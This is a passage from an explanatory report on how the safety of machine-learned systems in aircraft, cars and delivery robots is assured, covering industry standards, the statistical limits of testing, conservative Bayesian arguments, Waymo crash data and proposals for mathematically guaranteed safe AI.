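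Industry is writing a more detailed standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards. It also goes no higher than development assurance level C, which normally corresponds to major failure conditions. A traffic detector whose silent failure is hazardous would normally need level B, or level A on an autonomous aircraft. Developers could use the standard for such a detector only if the rest of the design justified a lower level for the learned part, the kind of reduction that Cima and colleagues oppose.

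The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also treats safety as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. A model can meet its threshold on the specified inputs, and so count as correct, while making errors on every input of a kind the specification left out.

SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026. In late October, the web page of EUROCAE's working group WG-114 still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The planned documents on use cases and reinforcement learning have a target date of June 2027.

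Separate research addresses the highest assurance level, DAL A. FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a safety case from explicit premises for a learned system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. It uses the "overarching properties", an alternative to detailed process rules. Roughly, a developer must show that the specified behaviour is the right one, that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable operating conditions, and that anything else it does is harmless. The reviewer must still decide which conditions were foreseeable.

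### What road-vehicle standards ask for

Car makers use several standards to cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a coding error. ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example when a camera system classifies a white lorry as sky. Most of a learned model's errors fall under ISO 21448.

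ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios by changing the design and testing it. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and long road tests, and have to argue that few enough remain. Known and unknown scenarios don't correspond exactly to in-distribution and out-of-distribution error. A rare event is in-distribution if the training process could have recorded it, even if the engineers don't know about it. Engineers may also know about frozen roads but have no data from one, so a known scenario can be out-of-distribution.

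ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* says the specification covers the risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" of AI elements in a vehicle. Slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety-engineering firm, quote the specification as stating that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low residual risk are not possible. The developer therefore has to propose and defend the evidence that the residual risk is acceptably low.

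UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is organised around the safety case. The developer states claims, supports them, and has an independent assessor look for gaps. The standard doesn't prescribe a set of road tests or a passing score. After deployment, the developer tracks safety performance indicators, measurements chosen to show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

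One such indicator is the share of encounters that are unfamiliar, a term in the robot's failure-rate formula. With the company's other figures unchanged, the target allows a share of up to about 0.0019, or one encounter in 520. If later review of the recordings finds one in 300, the safety case has failed, and the company should restrict the robots even if no one has been hurt.

A UN working party has amended and approved a proposed global regulation on automated driving systems, according to the document record for *ADS* (2025), a submission by the motor-industry associations CLEPA and OICA about the proposal's wording on AI.

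### The limits of testing

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone cannot verify the aviation target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. By the rule of three, verifying it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000.

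A safety case that relies on redundancy has to show that the redundant systems fail independently. Two independent systems that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if even 1% of one system's failures also affect the other, they would fail together about once in 3 million hours. Showing that the systems are independent enough would require measuring joint failures at that one-in-a-billion rate, which is too low to measure. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same recordings have even more in common than those versions did.

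Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about a system's failure rate, represented by a flat prior, and then sees it run for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it will survive another $T$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+T}.$$

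After 10,000 hours of testing without a failure, the assessor should give even odds that the system will last another 10,000 hours, and a one in 100,000 chance that it will last a billion. Much higher confidence must come from a source other than the test.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) has the best-known calculation of how far driverless road vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 100 cars running day and night would need 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

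All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. A software update or a new city can change the failure rate, and then the hours or miles logged before the change no longer count in full.

### Adding evidence from before the test

The flat prior is too pessimistic for an assessor who has already checked the design, the training data and the simulation results. A full prior distribution is hard to justify, because its shape in the tail may determine the result and nobody has good reasons for choosing one shape over another. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and others, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

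Suppose the assessor believes, before the test, that there is a probability $\theta$ that the robot's true conflict risk is no more than $\epsilon$. The target is $p_0$, which is larger than $\epsilon$. The least favourable prior puts all of $\theta$ at exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p_0$, since a robot that only just misses its target is the hardest kind of unsafe robot to catch. After $n$ encounters without a conflict, confidence that the robot meets the target is at least

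$$\frac{\theta e^{-n\epsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\epsilon}+(1-\theta)e^{-np_0}}.$$

For a target of $10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon=10^{-7}$, reaching 95% confidence takes the following number of encounters.

| Belief before the test that the risk is at most $10^{-7}$ | Conflict-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 0.83 million |

A sceptical assessor needs more data than the rule of three requires, and a confident one needs much less. The method shows where the confidence comes from. At the aviation target, with $\epsilon=10^{-10}$ and a prior belief of 90%, the assessor still needs 830 million hours. A realistic test of 100,000 hours would raise that belief by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

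In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo drew more confidence from short tests by starting from the probability that a program has no faults. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults and it then runs for $t$ hours without failing, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours is at least 97%, compared with 50% under the flat prior. This bound holds whatever the program's failure rate would be if it did have faults.

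Engineers may be able to argue that a small, conventional fallback is probably free of errors, such as code that applies the brakes when a laser scanner detects something within a fixed distance, but nobody expects a learned model to be. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to combine the two kinds of component in 2012. The probability that both fail on a given demand is at most the probability that the learned model fails multiplied by the probability that the fallback is imperfect. If the learned planner makes a dangerous choice in one encounter in 10,000 and engineers are 99% sure that the braking code is perfect, the limit is $10^{-6}$. The result doesn't assume that failures are independent, but "perfect" has to mean that the braking code prevents harm from every dangerous choice, including when a sweeper would swing into the robot after it stopped.

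Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply this reasoning to driverless cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (2022). They prove that a company can justify starting with a small fleet and using its safe record to support a somewhat larger one, without proving the final death rate before the first car drives. But each step assumes that the next period will resemble the last. A company that expands to freeways or a snowy city can't carry over all of its confidence, because conservative priors protect against optimism about the failure rate but don't account for a change in $u$.

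### What Waymo's fleet data can show

Waymo's driverless mileage is now about equal to Kalra and Paddock's smallest requirement. Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Injury crashes are common enough to make the estimated reduction statistically strong. If the figure rests on 200 Waymo crashes, for example, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 84%, ignoring uncertainty in the human rate. The comparison with human drivers raises larger doubts. Waymo did the analysis itself, people don't report all their minor crashes, and the human rate has to be adjusted to the streets where Waymo drives. These problems could shift the figure by a fair amount, but they seem unlikely to account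 for a fivefold difference.

There is less evidence on serious injuries. An earlier analysis by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found a large reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but the interval was very wide because there were so few such crashes. A fleet nearly five times as large gives a better estimate, and the data can probably support a claim that these crashes are substantially rarer than with human drivers.

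Waymo's data can't yet support a precise claim about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. If there had been no deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars, the data would just about show that the fleet was no worse than human drivers. With two deaths, the 95% interval for the fleet's death rate would run from 8% to 250% of the human rate. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, so it isn't closely comparable to the rate for a fleet that has driven mainly in cities.

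Fleet data include unfamiliar situations at the rate the cars encountered them, which makes the data better evidence than a test on held-out recordings. But the data cover only earlier software on the roads where it was driven. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes without injuring anyone, so those events did not appear in the injury statistics. The city miles that make up most of the record could not have revealed the problem either.

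The figures also don't show whether the cars' predicted probabilities are accurate. A fleet can be safer than human drivers even if its model understates small risks tenfold, as long as the planner keeps wide margins. An assessor who wants to know whether the margins could safely be reduced would need data on predicted risks as well as crashes.

### Guarantees from world models

Some researchers think that testing will never be enough for very capable AI systems and want mathematical guarantees instead. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the main proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

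- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

For the delivery robot, the proof might show that no path the planner can choose has a conflict probability above $10^{-6}$ under the world model. This would improve on testing because it would cover every path, including those the planner finds by exploiting a learned score, and could cover events far too rare to sample.

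The proof doesn't remove errors in the world model, just as extra runs don't remove errors in a simulator. If the model understates by a factor of ten how often people stumble, which is an in-distribution error, the proof remains valid but the robot can exceed its limit tenfold. The proof also doesn't cover anything missing from the model, such as sweepers that turn, and such an omission is an out-of-distribution error.

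A cautious world model can cover some in-distribution and some out-of-distribution error. It could allow for any pedestrian movement up to a maximum speed, as Contreras and colleagues' fallback does, instead of assigning probabilities to the movements. The proof would then hold for anyone below that speed, even if they do something nobody has recorded. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues allow for such world models, which represent uncertainty as a set of possibilities without assigning a single probability to each. They also propose comparing the model's predictions with events during operation and switching to a verified backup when the two don't match. Wider sets leave the robot less room to move, and the comparison detects an error only once events have started to differ from the predictions.

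Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a system in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that handles uncertainty about the world model by keeping many theories of how the world works and updating the probability of each as data arrive. Averaging the theories' predictions can hide a serious harm that only an unlikely theory predicts, so the system looks for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

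The reasoning for data that need not come from one fixed distribution goes roughly as follows. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its probability before any data. The data can be misleading, but with probability at least $1-\delta$ they never push the true theory's probability below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. In that case the true risk of an action $x$ satisfies

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*)\ \le\ \max_{\tau:\,P(\tau\mid D)\,\ge\,\delta P(\tau^*)}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau),$$

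because the true theory is one of those over which the maximum runs. Here $D$ is the data so far.

In the sweeper example, suppose the system gives a probability of one in a million to the theory that the sweeper will swing round, under which the risk of crossing is 0.2. The average risk from this theory is $2\times10^{-7}$, which a limit of $10^{-6}$ would allow. With $\delta=0.01$ and an assumption that the true theory started with a probability of at least one in a million, the cautious rule considers every theory with a probability above $10^{-8}$. This includes the turning theory, so the rule uses a risk of 0.2 and blocks the crossing without needing any sweeper data.

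The guarantee can therefore cover kinds of cases missing from the data, but only if at least one theory in the set describes the new case correctly. If every theory treated paused vehicles as parked, the set would fail in the same way as an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake.

The bound also protects against in-distribution error, but it makes the robot overestimate the risk. After 100,000 encounters with a true conflict risk of $10^{-5}$, the data typically favour the correct theory over one with a risk of $10^{-4}$ by a factor of about 800. If the two theories started out equally probable, the higher-risk one still has a probability of about 1/800, far above the cut-off of $10^{-8}$. The robot would therefore act as if the risk were at least ten times its true value. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also show that, for independent cases from a single distribution, the bound holds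 once there is enough data, but their result doesn't specify how much is needed.

The cautious rule can easily prevent a robot from doing anything. For any given action, there will usually be a theory with a probability above one in 100 million in which that action ends badly. Raising the cut-off allows more actions but makes the rule more likely to discard the true theory. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of computing the probabilities and finding the worst plausible theory.

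Andrew Dickson argues more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. Engineers can get good models of a bridge or a circuit, but Dickson doubts that anyone can get sufficiently complete models of people, biology or whole societies, where the most serious AI risks lie. Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't supply the missing knowledge of the world.

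Supporters can reply that a model can be useful without being complete, which is convincing for narrow systems. A proof that a robot can always stop within two metres needs only a few facts about brakes, friction and weight, and engineers can test each of them. The objection is stronger against a learned world model that covers everything the robot might meet. In practice, a neural network would also have to estimate the Bayesian oracle's probabilities. The calculation depends on accurate estimates for unlikely theories, but the network would have to learn these small probabilities from limited data.
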